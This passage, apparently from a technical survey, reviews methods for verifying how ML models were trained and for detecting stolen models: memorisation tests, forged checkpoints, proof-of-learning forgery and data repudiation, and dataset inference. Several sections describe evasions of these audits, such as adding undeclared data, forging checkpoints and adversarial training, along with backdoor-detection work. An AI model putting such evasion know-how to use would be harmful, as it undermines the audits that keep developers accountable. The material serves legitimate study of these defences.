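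Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues at Stanford (2025) later confirmed that larger models also remember recent data best. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* tests whether a suspect model derives from an owner's language model. The team ranked the owner's training examples by the probability the suspect model assigns to them, then correlated that ranking with the order of training. If the owner shuffled the data at random, an independent model can correlate with that order only by chance, whatever the data contain, so the p-value is exact. The p-value was around $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Two Pythia models of the same size, trained separately on nearly the same text in different orders, showed almost no correlation with each other's training order.

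This test needs no checkpoints from the suspect model. It shows that the owner's training run influenced the suspect model, but not what else that model was trained on.

### Data left out

A developer may claim more data than he used, for instance safety examples that he never trained on. To check, the verifier finds the level that 10% of the validation examples' memorisation deltas fall below. She then divides the share of the interval's declared examples below that level by 10%. Suppose 1% of the declared examples fall below it after honest training. If the developer skipped half of the declared examples at random, the share becomes $0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 5.5\%$, and the ratio is 0.55.

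The ratio is meant to be an upper limit on the share of data the developer skipped. In the GPT-2 tests, Choi and colleagues left out 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of an interval's data, and a 1% sample was enough to tell an honest interval from one with even a small omission. The estimate was sometimes slightly below the true share. The derivation also assumes that data is omitted at random, but a developer with something to hide has no reason to choose it that way. A high ratio is therefore only a reason to repeat the interval.

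### Checkpoints that training did not produce

A prover can hide data by joining the start of one training run to the end of another, which leaves the data the second run used before the join out of the record. Jia and colleagues had shown that the jump in the weights reveals the join. Memorisation provides a second sign that requires no retraining. When Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, the model after the join showed no memorisation of the data it had, according to the record, been trained on before it.

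Smoothing out the jump does not help a forger. In one experiment, a model was trained up to the fifth checkpoint, and the remaining checkpoints were invented along a straight line to a final set of weights. They were spaced so that the validation loss exactly followed the curve of an honest run. The memorisation pattern was still missing, and the verifier needed only 1% of the data to detect this. This also weakens forgeries made of many tiny updates, since invented checkpoints contain no trace of the data supposedly used to train them.

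### Data added

Undeclared data is the hardest case, because the verifier cannot measure how well a model remembers examples she has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one GPT-2 training interval, the memorisation test did not detect the addition.

Adding undeclared data produced a visible spike in the distance between checkpoints, both with 50% more data and with 5% more, which was code from GitHub. Repeating the interval with only the declared data then gave different weights. A prover could bring the distance back to normal by dropping the same amount of declared data, but the omission test would catch that. Because a prover could also add data to every interval so that none stands out, the verifier always repeats a few random intervals to learn how far honest training moves the weights.

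### What the check costs

The memorisation tests take about 1.3% of the computation of training. The verifier samples 1% of the examples in every interval and calculates about four losses for each, and a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step. This figure excludes repeating any of the training. With 18 intervals, repeating one adds another 5.6%, more than four times as much as all the memorisation tests. The total rises quickly if a suspicious record or a cautious verifier leads to more intervals being repeated.

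### Cheating that the tests miss

Choi and colleagues list several attacks that their protocol cannot detect. A modest amount of extra data in a few intervals stays within normal variation, so the tests cannot settle most copyright claims or find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. Small direct edits to the weights also go undetected. A prover might temporarily lower the learning rate below the reported value to shrink a suspicious jump. Combinations of attacks might also get past defences that stop each one alone.

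The protocol does not cover models that generate their own data during training, as in reinforcement learning, because the prover cannot hash data that does not exist yet. If new data arrive in large batches, the prover can compute a new seed for each batch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also notes that few experiments support the method and that the code could be malicious. A verifier who repeats a training interval with the prover's program also runs any malicious code hidden in it.

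*PoTS* (2025) checks for backdoors during training. An auditor follows the declared batches and settings step by step and measures how sensitive the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into predictions of the next word, is to changes in the input. In tests with triggers in up to 10% of the training data, this substantially reduced the backdoor's success. Catching a deviation early also avoids wasting computation on the rest of the run.

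In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) object to memorisation tests because a model that remembers the declared data may also have been trained on undeclared poisoned data. Their system records every update. It makes a short sketch of the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashing the result. Each record contains sketches from before and after the update and hashes of the batch and the optimiser's state. A chain of signatures links the records, and the state after one update must match the state before the next. Any change to the weights that leaves the sketch the same must alter many weights at once. The system also replays randomly chosen updates exactly, though this will probably miss undeclared data used in only a few updates. Someone with the training data can later check whether a given passage was in the run.

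For a model of 2 billion weights, this used at most 1.11 times as much memory and made training take at most 1.19 times as long, far below the fivefold slowdown of Donaghy and colleagues' exact replay. Because the replays happen alongside training, a verifier does not need to match the trainer's chips. The weak point is the program that signs the records, because it runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer cannot alter the program or copy its behaviour.

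With cryptographic proofs, a model's provider could answer questions about its training data without revealing the data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZkAudit has the provider commit to the dataset and the weights and prove that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of a calculation on the committed data and weights, such as a search for a particular text. The provider has to prove the whole training run first, which limits this approach to small models.

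### Denying that an example was used

A training record can also be used as a defence. Suppose a patient's lawyer runs a membership inference attack and concludes that the patient's scan was in the training set. The company could produce a record of a training run that reaches nearly the same weights without the scan.

This works because a training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. In a batch of 100 images, replacing one image changes the average by a hundredth of the difference between the two images' gradients. If that difference is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weights differ by 0.0002 after the step.

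*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) first used this attack against unlearning, the removal of an example's influence from a trained model, which a company might have to do when somebody asks it to delete their data. The attack targeted proof-of-learning, which came from co-author Papernot's own group. Instead of retraining, the company replaces every batch in its training record that contains the deleted example. For each replacement, it draws many random batches from the remaining data and keeps the one whose gradient is closest to the original batch's. The resulting errors were below $10^{-4}$, and about $10^{-6}$ for large batches.

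Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used this to answer accusations with what they call a proof of repudiation. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and chose each substitute batch from 200 candidates. Reusing substitutes for many examples at once reduced the computation about a thousandfold. They counted a repudiation as valid if the substituted run produced a model very close to the original and membership inference attacks gave the same results for both. At least 98.8% of the MNIST examples and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 examples had valid repudiations. For the two attacks designed to make few false accusations, the figures were 99.9% and 95.7%.

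In their view, it does not matter that people can forge proofs-of-learning, because the accuser has to prove that the company used the scan. A company that shows it could have reached the same model without the scan has raised a reasonable doubt. The same reasoning would help a company that had trained on data it had no right to use. A company might also use substitutes that contain a given example to claim it trained on data it left out, though Kong and colleagues only outline this variant.

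The method fails for unusual examples, because no combination of ordinary ones produces the same gradient. Kong and colleagues proved this for a simple linear classifier trained on one example at a time. People whose data resemble nobody else's, often members of minorities, are therefore the easiest to identify, and the company will find it hardest to deny using their data. The company also has to keep the size of its dataset secret, because the substituted record contains at least one fewer example.

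### How close the substitutes come

Even if membership inference attacks give matching answers, a verifier might still reject the substitute record, because she would compare its errors with those that hardware noise causes. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, using four models with 1,600 to 5.7 million weights. With 32-bit numbers, honestly repeating a step never produced an error above about $10^{-6}$, and the error was often around $10^{-8}$. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest error from honest repetition.

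Replacing a single example was sometimes much easier. The error ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the error from honestly repeating the training, depending on the example and the stage of training. An example that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so almost any other well-predicted example can replace it. But few examples are well predicted early in training, and the forger has to replace the example in every epoch, including the first. The gap between forged and honest errors was smallest with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that speeds up training and makes honest repetition noisier. With bfloat16, the errors from replacing one example in 100 were sometimes as small as honest errors.

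Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can detect the existing attacks. Detection depends on a tight error threshold, which is hard to set when the trainer and verifier use different chips. In one of their tests, a verifier with an RTX 4090 saw errors of $10^{-8}$ when she repeated her own run. A threshold at that level would reject an honest trainer who had used a Tesla V100, because his record could differ by $10^{-6}$ on her machine. Raising the threshold to accept him would allow a forger's errors to be 100 times larger.

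The thresholds in the proof-of-learning papers are looser still. Fang and colleagues' threshold, 0.8% of the distance between unrelated models, is roughly 0.6 for ResNet-20 over an interval of 100 steps. If the errors did not grow, a hundred substitutions with errors of $10^{-4}$ each would add up to about 0.01 and pass easily.

According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues would accept no error at all, because the same software on the same hardware can repeat a run exactly. Baluta and colleagues proved that existing methods of substituting data cannot meet that standard. Suliman and colleagues then asked whether any method could. For fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, they wrote exact substitution as a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but most are not valid images, with whole-number pixel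 values from 0 to 255 and a proper label. They conjecture that finding a valid solution takes an infeasible amount of computation.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare approximate substitutes are. Under some conditions on the model, the volume of data whose gradient lies within $\varepsilon$ of a target shrinks in proportion to

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

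Here $d$ is the number of values in an example, and $r$ is the number of directions in which changing the example barely changes the gradient. If $d - r$ is 10, a tolerance 100 times tighter makes the volume 10 billion times smaller.

Rarity alone does not stop a forger, who searches for substitutes instead of drawing them by chance. Dixit and colleagues reply that engineered data would look odd, and that a statistical test on the recorded batches could reveal it. Kong and colleagues' substitutes would pass such a test, since they are real training examples and appear about as often as in an honest run, but their errors are large. A forger thus seems to have to choose between natural data that fits poorly and engineered data that fits well but may be detected. This is not yet a guarantee, because the calculation covers a single step and a forger can spread adjustments over many.

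### Denials after a commitment

Exact proofs do not automatically rule out substitution either. A company could train on the substitute batches, prove every step, and end up with a slightly different model that keeps the influence of the deleted example. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a zero-knowledge system for proving that a company has removed data from a model, adds defences against two known attacks. In one, the company controls the supposedly random choice of batches. In the other, it replaces each deleted example with its nearest neighbour in the same class.

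Choi and colleagues' seed would stop a company from fabricating a denial after it is accused. Removing one scan from the dataset changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of every batch. The old checkpoints would no longer match the new record, and the verifier would detect the mismatch without setting a threshold.

A company that plans ahead can get around this by declaring a dataset without the scan, computing the seed from that dataset, and then adding the scan to a few batches during training. Its record still follows the prescribed order, and the addition is far too small for the memorisation and distance tests to detect.

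## Detecting a stolen model by its knowledge of the training data

Most checks on a training run require the trainer to provide something, such as checkpoints, a dataset or a proof. A thief who has copied a model will not provide any of these. Dataset inference needs only access to the suspect model and a few of the owner's private training examples. Owners can therefore use it on a model that went into service years ago, even if they never prepared for a dispute.

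### What a copy inherits

An image classifier divides all possible images into regions, one or more for each class, separated by decision boundaries. Adding a little noise to a cat photograph doesn't change its label if the photograph is far from any boundary, but may change it to "dog" if the photograph is close to one. Training pushes the boundaries away from the training examples, because each step lowers the loss on the images in the batch, and the loss on a cat photograph falls as the boundaries move away from it. A photograph that the model never trained on has no such influence, so it lies far from the boundaries only if it resembles training images that pushed them away.

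On average, then, training examples lie further from the decision boundaries than fresh examples of the same kind. Maini and colleagues call the distance to the boundaries the prediction margin. Their premise is that every copy inherits the difference in margin, because a thief always wants what the model learned from its data. A model trained on the stolen data clearly would. A model extracted through the original's interface only imitates the original's boundaries, but this also reproduces some of the extra distance around training images the thief has never seen. How much of that distance a copy keeps turned out to depend heavily on the method of theft.

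### Why many weak signals add up

The theory covers a linear classifier that sorts examples into two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example $x$ has two parts. The first part, $x_1 = y \cdot u$, is a fixed list of numbers $u$ multiplied by the label, so it identifies the class perfectly. The second part, $x_2$, is $D$ random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, unrelated to the class. The model computes $f(x) = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$, where each dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. Its prediction is the sign of $f(x)$, and the margin is $y \cdot f(x)$.

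The weights start at zero, and the model sees each of its $m$ training examples once. Each step adds $y \cdot x$ to the weights, so training ends with

$$w_1 = m\,u, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y^{(i)} x_2^{(i)}$$

The weights $w_2$ are useless for classification, but they contain the noise of every training example. Suppose $D$ is 2 and one example with label +1 has the noise (3, −1). Training adds (3, −1) to $w_2$. When the owner tests the same example again, this contribution raises its margin by $3 \times 3 + (-1) \times (-1) = 10$. A fresh example with the noise (1, 2) gains only 1, and one with (−1, 2) loses 5. For fresh examples, such gains and losses cancel out on average. For a training example, the contribution is a sum of squares and can't be negative. The first theorem gives the average difference in margin between training examples and fresh ones:

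$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[y f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{fresh}}[y f(x)] = D\sigma^2$$

The second theorem explains why a single example is such weak evidence. The noise of all the other training examples is also in $w_2$, and it scatters the margins with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{mD}\,\sigma^2$. Maini and colleagues work through a case with 50,000 training examples and 900 noise values. There the average difference is $900\sigma^2$ and the scatter about $6{,}700\sigma^2$. An outsider who guesses whether one example was in the training set will be right with probability

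$$1 - \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{D}{2m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a value drawn from the standard bell curve is below $z$. This comes to about 0.54, although the paper prints 0.526. The formula actually describes a slightly easier task, in which the outsider sees one training example and one fresh one and has to tell them apart. If he sees a single example and compares its margin with a cut-off halfway between the two averages, he is right about 52.7% of the time, which is close to the printed figure.

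The outsider's advantage over random guessing is inversely proportional to the square root of the size of the training set. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, later derived the same law for a simplified model of fine-tuning. With 100 times as many examples per class, the advantage falls to about a tenth. In their experiments with fine-tuned image classifiers, the advantage also fell as a power of the number of examples. They warn that the law may not hold for large networks trained from scratch, because the trace of a single example need not vanish in those networks.

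The third theorem covers the owner, who knows which examples are hers and can average over all of them. Averaging leaves the difference of $900\sigma^2$ unchanged but shrinks the scatter. If she compares the average margin of all $m$ training examples with that of $m$ fresh ones, the scatter of the difference is $\sqrt{2D}\,\sigma^2$, or about $42\sigma^2$. She accuses if the difference is above $450\sigma^2$, which is more than ten standard deviations from what either a stolen or an independent model would show. Her chance of reaching the right verdict is

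$$1 - \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{D}}{2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

which differs from 1 by about $10^{-26}$. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula. A larger set makes the trace of each example harder to see, but it also gives the owner more examples to average, and the two effects cancel.

They cancel only if she uses the whole training set, as *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* points out. With 10 examples, the same calculation gives the right verdict only about 56% of the time, and she would need about 2,400 to reach 99%. In experiments with real networks, 10 examples were often enough, so those networks must retain much more of each training example than the linear model does. The theorems explain why averaging helps, but they can't be used to estimate how many examples an owner has to reveal.

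### Measuring the distance in a real network

A deep network has no simple formula for the distance to a boundary, so Maini and colleagues estimate it in one of two ways, depending on how much access the owner has to the suspect model.

MinGD requires full access to the model, which is possible if, for instance, both parties have given their models to a neutral arbitrator or a court. It looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model assign it to a particular wrong class, using at most 500 steps of gradient descent on the pixels instead of the weights. It measures this change for each of ten classes by the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances, which gives 30 numbers per image. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-100, MinGD tries only the ten classes that the model considers most likely.

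Blind Walk requires only the label that the suspect model gives to each query. The owner draws a random pattern of noise and adds it to the image repeatedly until the label changes or she has taken 50 steps. The label for a picture of a ship might change to "aeroplane" after 12 steps in one direction and still be "ship" after 50 in another. She does this with 30 patterns, ten from each of three types of random noise, and records the distance each time. This also gives 30 numbers per image.

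Blind Walk usually separated stolen models from the control more clearly than MinGD, even though it uses less information. Maini and colleagues conjecture two reasons. The first is that adversarial examples exist even for images a model has trained on, so a small pocket of a wrong class may lie close to an image that is otherwise far from every boundary. A gradient search finds the pocket and gives a short distance, while random steps usually miss it and measure the typical distance to a boundary. The second is that gradient searches can be numerically unstable.

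### From thirty numbers to a verdict

The owner measures the 30 numbers on her own model, for private training images and for public images it has not trained on. She then trains a small two-layer network, the confidence regressor, to turn the 30 numbers into one score, which should be low for private images and high for public ones. An outsider attempting membership inference doesn't know the training set, so he usually has to train substitute models to learn how a model behaves on its training examples. The owner can learn this from her own model without revealing anything.

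She then measures the 30 numbers again on the suspect model, for a few private images and the same number of public ones, and applies the same regressor to them. A t-test divides the gap between the two groups' average scores by the gap that chance would typically produce, given how much the scores vary.

Suppose 10 private images have an average score of −0.5 and 10 public images an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.45. The observed gap of 1 is 2.2 times as large, which gives a p-value of about 2%. If the owner requires a p-value below 1%, the result is "inconclusive". With 20 images in each group and the same averages, the gap is 3.2 times the typical one and the p-value is about 0.15%, so the result is "stolen". The test is one-sided, so only lower scores for the private images count as evidence of theft.

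The regressor is trained only on distances from the owner's model, and the suspect model may have a different architecture with longer or shorter distances overall. The test compares two groups of images on the same suspect model, so a shift that raises or lowers all the scores equally does not change the gap between the groups. The regressor can still fail if the distances follow a different pattern in the suspect model, and Maini and colleagues' blog post suggests training it on several types of stolen copy to make it more robust.

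### Six thefts and a control

The victims were large image classifiers trained on the full CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training set. Earlier work on membership inference had often used small subsets, which makes a model overfit and the attack easier. Maini and colleagues then played the thief in six ways:

- training a different architecture on the stolen dataset ("new architecture")
- training a student on the stolen dataset and the victim's outputs ("distillation")
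- fine-tuning the stolen model on public images, with the victim's predictions as labels ("fine-tuning")
- training a copy of the stolen model on synthetic images only, without any real data ("data-free distillation")
- querying the victim with 500,000 unlabelled public images and training on the labels it returned ("extraction, labels")
- doing the same with the full list of probabilities ("extraction, probabilities")

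The data-free attack was designed to evade dataset inference. The thief generates images on which the copy and the original disagree, then trains the copy to match the original on them, so he never uses a photograph like those in the private training set.

The table shows the p-values when the owner reveals 10 private examples. "Original" is the victim's own model, and "independent" is the control. The paper gives most of the values only as powers of ten.

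| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, MinGD | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, MinGD | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-42}$ | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-44}$ |
| New architecture | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-14}$ |
| Distillation | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Fine-tuning | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Data-free distillation | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
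| Extraction, labels | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-1}$ |
| Extraction, probabilities | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-1}$ |
| Independent | 1 | 0.675 | 0.545 | 1 |

The test easily recognised the fine-tuned copy and the models trained on the stolen dataset. It was weakest for extraction on CIFAR-100, where Blind Walk gave a p-value of around 0.1, which is inconclusive at any usual significance threshold. The gap between the average scores was 0.11 for extraction using only labels and 0.18 for extraction using probabilities, compared with 1.97 for the original model. MinGD did better, with p-values around 0.01, but it needs full access to the suspect model.

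This weakness matters because an owner with a public interface has most reason to expect theft by extraction, and a rival is unlikely to give her full access to its model without a court order. Maini and colleagues point out that an extractor uses the victim model only to label his own images, which transfers much less private knowledge than training on the private data. They add that extraction with labels and data-free distillation are the most expensive thefts because they need the most queries.

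The p-values in the table are also lower than an owner should expect from a single test that reveals 10 examples. The researchers drew 10 examples at random 100 times, ran the test each time, and combined the p-values with the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.1 and 0.0001 is about 0.0002.

The control was also too easy to identify as independent. An independent model should treat private and public images alike, so the gap should be close to zero. On CIFAR-100 with Blind Walk, the control's gap was −1.79, almost as large as the original model's but in the opposite direction. This is probably because the control had trained on the same test images that served as the public examples, a choice that *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* criticises as a source of bias.

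### Shared data and larger datasets

Maini and colleagues ran a better control on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View that has a large set of extra images besides its training and test sets. They treated the training set as the owner's private data and trained the competitor's model on the extra images plus a varying share of the private ones. When that share was zero, the model had trained on neither of the groups that the test compares. The test then gave a p-value of 0.31 with 10 revealed examples, and the p-value rose as the owner revealed more.

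When the competitor had used 30% of the private images, the p-value was 0.008, and when he had used all of them it was 0.003. The paper concludes that the test becomes more confident as the overlap grows, but the increase is small. The gap between the average scores was 0.50 at 30% overlap, 0.58 at 70% and 0.57 at 100%. The test can therefore show that a competitor used the owner's data, but it gives little indication of how much he used. The experiment tested no overlaps between 0% and 30%, so it does not show whether the test would detect a competitor who mixed a few stolen images into a large dataset of his own.

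SVHN was also simple enough that a thief could query the victim model with only random noise, train on the answers, and get a copy that classified 90.2% of the test images correctly. Dataset inference gave a p-value of around 0.01 for this copy.

Extracting a model trained on ImageNet took too many queries to be practical at the time, so the ImageNet experiment covered only theft of the dataset. To simulate this, the researchers took three publicly available models with different architectures, all trained on ImageNet, and treated one as the victim and ImageNet as its private data. With 10 examples, the test linked the other two models to the victim's training data with p-values of about 0.001 or less. This is good evidence that models retain some information about their training examples even after training on more than a million images.

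### How many examples and how many queries

For most of the thefts, the owner had to reveal 20 to 40 private examples to keep the false positive rate at 1%. The paper's summary gives the limit as 50. For model extraction using output probabilities on CIFAR-100, full access to the suspect model reduced the number from 40 to 20.

The paper reports fewer than 30,000 queries for 100 examples, or 300 each, which is an average of 10 steps in each of the 30 directions. If the label never changes within 50 steps, an example takes 1,500 queries. *VeriDIP* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses this figure to criticise the method. At these rates, a test with 10 private and 10 public examples would take between 6,000 and 30,000 queries.

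Like an extractor, the owner must now send many queries without attracting attention. Her queries may be easier to spot because they repeat the same few photographs with increasing amounts of noise. Hu and colleagues note that a suspect who notices the test can refuse to answer or return random labels. The owner can send fewer queries by testing each example in fewer directions. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, 10 directions were enough for most thefts, which cuts the number of queries to a third. Beyond 10 directions, testing a new example was more informative than testing the same one in more directions.

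Hu and colleagues avoid the long walks by using membership inference itself as the signal. Their test queries each example once and compares how well the suspect model predicts private and public examples. They use the private examples that influence the model most, which they find in advance by training 100 extra models on random halves of the data. Revealing five of these examples was enough to identify every type of stolen copy they tried on CIFAR-10, at a 1% limit. The method needs the suspect model's confidence, so it does not work on an interface that returns only labels. Training 100 extra models is also practical only for a small model.

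Their experiments cast some doubt on the claim that dataset inference does not depend on overfitting. Without the preselected examples, the stronger version of their test needed 23 to 87 random private examples on CIFAR-10, where the model was about 12 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on fresh data. It needed 430 to 1,600 on a table of census records, where the difference was less than one point. Their test differs from Maini and colleagues', but both look for traces of the training examples, and a model that generalises well has fewer of those traces. Blind Walk would have been hard to run on the census data, because there is no small step from one occupation to another.

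### Replies on fine-tuning

Two statements by Maini and colleagues about fine-tuning seem to conflict. In their results, they write that it does not affect dataset inference because it does not remove what the model learned from the private data. In their discussion, they accept that a thief who extracts a copy and then fine-tunes it on a different dataset will be harder to catch.

The statements concern different thefts. The fine-tuned model in the table started from the victim's own weights and trained for only five epochs on the victim's predictions, so fine-tuning had little chance to erase what the victim's model had learned. The thief in the discussion starts from an extracted copy, for which the test is already weaker, and moves it further from the victim's model. The experiments did not cover this case.

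For that thief, the authors reply that the loss of evidence is "expected and desired", because he has to spend more on training and his copy may lose accuracy as it forgets what it had learned. But nobody measured how much the extra fine-tuning would cost. If the thief needed only a small fraction of the original training budget to escape detection, the reply would not reassure the owner much.

Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuned copies were the easiest to detect with their test. On CIFAR-10, the simpler version of the test needed 24 private examples to identify a fine-tuned copy, compared with 42 for the original model and 185 for an extracted one. But the thief in their experiment had 40% of the private training set and fine-tuned on it, which reinforced the model's memorization of those images. Fine-tuning on only the thief's own data would not have this effect.

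### Replies on differential privacy

A thief, or an owner who wants to protect the people in her data, can train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the finished model. The usual method caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. A training procedure $A$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set $O$ of possible resulting models,

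$$\Pr[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(S') \in O] + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, including one person's record can make any outcome at most 11% more likely.

Maini and colleagues expected dataset inference to survive differential privacy, though they did not test this. Differential privacy can stop membership inference, but it greatly reduces accuracy. They argued that stopping dataset inference would take an even smaller $\varepsilon$, because the method adds up the signals of many examples. They concluded that an owner could probably choose an $\varepsilon$ that protects individuals and still leaves the test working.

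Hu and colleagues derived a lower limit on the p-value that their own test can reach for a model with a given $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10 revealed examples on CIFAR-10, the p-value cannot fall below 0.156, so the owner cannot get a significant result at the 1% level, however good her attack is. By the same formula, the limit would drop below 0.001 if she revealed 100 examples, which fits the argument that many examples make up for a weak signal. A low limit does not guarantee that the test will succeed, but Hu and colleagues report that theirs still worked on models with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the limit is practically zero even with 10 examples. They consider $\varepsilon = 0.1$ unlikely in practice because it damages accuracy too much.

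A related test for encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use, also worked after private training. In *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025), private training weakened the evidence against one suspect encoder, raising its p-value from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-14}$, and made little difference for the other three. These encoders were trained with $\varepsilon = 50$, which allows one example to make an outcome about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely. That guarantees almost no privacy, so the experiment is little evidence of how the test would perform against a thief who uses a strict privacy guarantee.

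## False accusations and missed thefts

A p-value of $10^{-8}$ supports an accusation only if an independent model would almost never produce one that low. Maini and colleagues' main control was a poor guide to how often that happens, because it had trained on the test's own public images. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Sebastian Szyller and three co-authors built a fairer control, and the test flagged it as stolen.

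### Innocent models that look stolen

Szyller's team split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves. The owner trained on one half and an innocent competitor on the other, so their models learned from different photographs of the same kind. The team kept the original code, used the CIFAR-10 test set as the public images, and ran Blind Walk with 10 private examples. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100. In a separate experiment, a thief stole the owner's whole training set and tried to hide the theft.

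| Suspect model | Correct answer | p-value, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own model | Stolen | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-30}$ |
| Competitor, trained on the other half | Independent | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
| Thief, stolen data and adversarial training | Stolen | 0.15 | 0.43 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the average scores was 1.14 for the competitor and 1.62 for the owner's model. Revealing more private examples, up to 100, only increased the confidence of the false accusation. On CIFAR-100, the competitor's gap was much smaller (0.32 against 1.80), and the verdict would be borderline at a 1% limit.

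Szyller's team explain this by the similarity of the models. They prove that two networks trained on the same kind of data have, with a probability of at least one half, nearly the same average margin on any image, within an error that grows with the network's depth. Similarity alone does not fully explain the result, because the competitor's model had seen neither the owner's images nor the public ones. If both groups were random draws from one source, its results should have been similar for both. The gap suggests that CIFAR-10's training and test photographs differ in a way that affects the distances, or that the code handles them differently. Maini and colleagues' control on SVHN did not have this problem, so the problem may depend on the dataset. An owner who followed the published procedure on CIFAR-10 would have accused an innocent competitor.

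The team also reworked the original theory of the linear classifier. In that theory, the owner's chance of a correct verdict rises with $D$, the number of noise values in each example. But noise also hides the signal that the classifier needs. When the signal is weak, accuracy on new examples is at most $\Phi(10/\sqrt{D})$. This comes to 63% for the 900 noise values in Maini and colleagues' worked case, and 99.9% for 10. An accurate classifier therefore needs a small $D$, and the chance of wrongly accusing an independent model is then

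$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of private examples that the owner reveals and $m$ is the size of the training set. With $D = 10$ and $m = 50{,}000$, an owner who reveals 10,000 images still makes a false accusation 31% of the time if she accuses whenever the gap is more than half of what the theory predicts for a stolen model. If she instead required a p-value below 1%, nearly all of these cases would be inconclusive. The formula is therefore a better measure of how weak the evidence is than of how often false accusations happen, and the experiments are the stronger part of the paper.

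Two attempted repairs failed. Adding some of the competitor's images to the public examples that train the confidence regressor left the competitor's p-value at about $10^{-11}$. Using a regressor with four layers instead of two gave $10^{-7}$. Szyller's team concluded that dataset inference suits only owners whose data come from a source that nobody else has. That is hard to guarantee, since two firms in the same region may buy synthetic financial records from the same vendor. The team still called the method promising.

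### Stolen copies that escape

Maini and colleagues' test had easily recognised models trained on the stolen dataset, but the thief in Szyller's study evaded it with adversarial training. This replaces each training image with a version altered to fool the model, so the model learns to keep its answer when an image changes slightly. Afterwards, the private images no longer stood out in Blind Walk. The gap between them and other images fell from 1.59 to 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.58 to 0.11 on CIFAR-100.

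The thief's model lost accuracy, dropping from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Szyller's team consider this loss acceptable for a thief who can recover the accuracy by fine-tuning on more data, and they cite newer adversarial training methods that lose less. Adding more noise did not help the owner. With limits between 25 and 200 steps per walk, the p-values stayed between 0.08 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.39 and 0.50 on CIFAR-100.

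An extractor can use the same technique without seeing the private data. A thief who copied the weights may not have enough data to use it, but the findings do not cover that case. The study also did not test MinGD, which needs full access to the model. A court could order that access, but an owner would probably run Blind Walk first to decide whether a lawsuit is worth the expense, so Blind Walk's errors matter even if a better test is available later.

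### Accusers who prepare their own evidence

The accuser is honest in all these cases. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined what a dishonest accuser could do. All four people who wrote the previous paper also co-wrote this one, so it is not an outside check on their work.

The survey covered 16 ownership tests, 11 based on watermarks and 5 on fingerprints, with dataset inference counted as a fingerprint. All 16 follow roughly the same procedure. The accuser publishes a commitment to her model and to a set of test inputs, usually with the answers she expects from a copy. Later, a judge runs both models on those inputs. He upholds the claim if the suspect's model gives enough of the expected answers and the accuser's commitment is older than the suspect's.

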